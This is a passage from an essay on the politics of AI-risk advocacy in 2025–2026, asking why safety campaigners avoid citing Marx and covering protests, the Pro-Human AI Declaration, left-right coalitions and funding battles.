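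Häggström rejected this as unhelpful finger-pointing. An AI safety researcher who had heard capitalism blamed mainly by people who also called him a eugenicist might well become wary of the subject. This is also an inference, and a limited one, because Torres's critics could disagree with him about eugenics and still find Marx useful.

Häggström himself was not wary of the association. He ended by calling on the two camps to stop fighting, with the words "AI ethicists and AI safetyists – unite!", a play on the last line of the *Communist Manifesto*. Many people know that slogan without having read the book.

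### Experts or a popular movement

AI safety researchers may also avoid Marx because they want to keep support from both American parties. Industry and the left already distrust effective altruists for opposite reasons. A former Biden administration official told Politico that Silicon Valley places them close to Elizabeth Warren, a senator known for attacking big companies, while the left in Washington regards them as "the devil". Citing Marx approvingly would confirm Silicon Valley's suspicion and might do little to win over the left.

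Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues against building a popular movement. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the mild support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that campaigners who take up every complaint about AI, from data centres to child safety, will end up with laws that leave out the risk of extinction. Transformer reports that others in the field have similar worries. These arguments apply to popular causes in general, including right-wing ones, so we can't treat them as a rule against left-wing language.

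Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing alliances at the American campaign group Humans First, calls this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass some law about AI in any case, and that its contents will depend on which organised groups take part. He warns that the field's concerns "will be left out" if it stays out of politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy does not believe that safety campaigners can match that power without allies.

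Transformer sides with McCoy. It argues that the field has already tried relying on a few well-connected experts and that this is not working. It cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI, and argues that people who worry about their jobs are already close to worrying about gradual disempowerment. It also points out that customers, workers, investors and voters have more influence over a large company than researchers do. Marx placed his hopes in one of these groups, the workers.

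The protests so far have been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. The previous month, around 300 had marched past technology companies' offices in London. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, that march was the largest ever held solely about the risks of AI. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does. Campaigners had been divided between those two concerns for years.

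On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the danger of extinction and had posted in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but many people on social media were delighted. Transformer saw this as a reason to give angry people a political movement to join, but an organisation that fears being blamed for the next attack could instead speak more cautiously about the rich.

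### Allies on the left and the right

In February 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose writing had done more than almost anyone's to spread the fear of extinction from AI, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist and has spent his career attacking billionaires, but they were evidently not afraid to be seen with him. Garrison Lovely had looked for common ground between socialists and AI safety researchers in a Jacobin story two years earlier.

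Most of the new alliances also include the right. In March 2026, a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions, "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines". This is close to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, put in plain language.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration whose supporters included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups. The declaration has 34 principles, and one of its five themes is avoiding concentrations of power. It also calls for criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

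The old quarrels had faded enough for people on both sides to endorse the same declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" in 2023. Dawn reports that she endorsed the declaration, as did Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of that risk. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader also endorsed it.

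The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that has campaigned on existential risk for years, published polling on the principles in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The institute also announced advertisements costing up to $8 million in five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and Michigan. A volunteer campaign wants its members to question candidates of both parties during the presidential primaries about jobs and child safety as well as catastrophic risks.

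A document that Bannon and Beck were meant to support was unlikely to mention Marx. This is the clearest case where an author who saw the parallel would have had a practical reason to leave it out. But nothing suggests that anyone proposed mentioning him, and political declarations rarely credit theorists of any kind. The same authors might write quite differently in an academic paper.

Humans First shows that being thought left-wing can expose a group to attack. One of its co-founders, Joe Allen, was a correspondent for Bannon's programme War Room, according to a report on the declaration by Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment news site. Yet The Daily Wire, a conservative site, attacked the group as a left-wing operation presented as populist. The Daily Wire relied on NBC News reporting that one organiser had spent years with the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change.

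Spitfire News criticised the group from the other direction, for praising the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. McCoy told supporters that the fight had given him "weird bedfellows". If a former job with climate campaigners is enough to prompt an attack, an approving quotation from *Capital* would give opponents even better material. Campaigners therefore have a motive to avoid citing Marx, but that doesn't show that they acted on it, and researchers who write papers are less exposed to such attacks.

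By spring 2026, it had become easier to criticize AI companies and their owners. Groups outside the AI safety field had long done so. In July 2025, a coalition that included the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, condemned the Trump administration's AI plan as written "by and for tech billionaires". McCoy now uses similar language on behalf of people who fear extinction. He calls unemployment and surveillance symptoms, and says the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who want to concentrate power in their own companies.

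The new alliances have done less for criticism of capitalism itself. Conservatives can join a campaign against particular companies or in defence of children, families and churches, but many would leave if it opposed private ownership. A group that works only with the left can criticise private ownership more freely, but it would lose the bipartisan support that the declaration's organisers sought.

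McCoy's version also differs from Marx's on whether better owners would help, which is the point that matters most for structural AI risk. In his version, billionaires are dangerous because they want power and nobody restrains them, so replacing them with better people might help. Marx thought a kinder owner would face the same competitors and have to make the same decisions. Sherman is closer to Marx when he says campaigners need to make unsafe AI "bad for business", because that would change what every company has to do to survive, whoever runs it.
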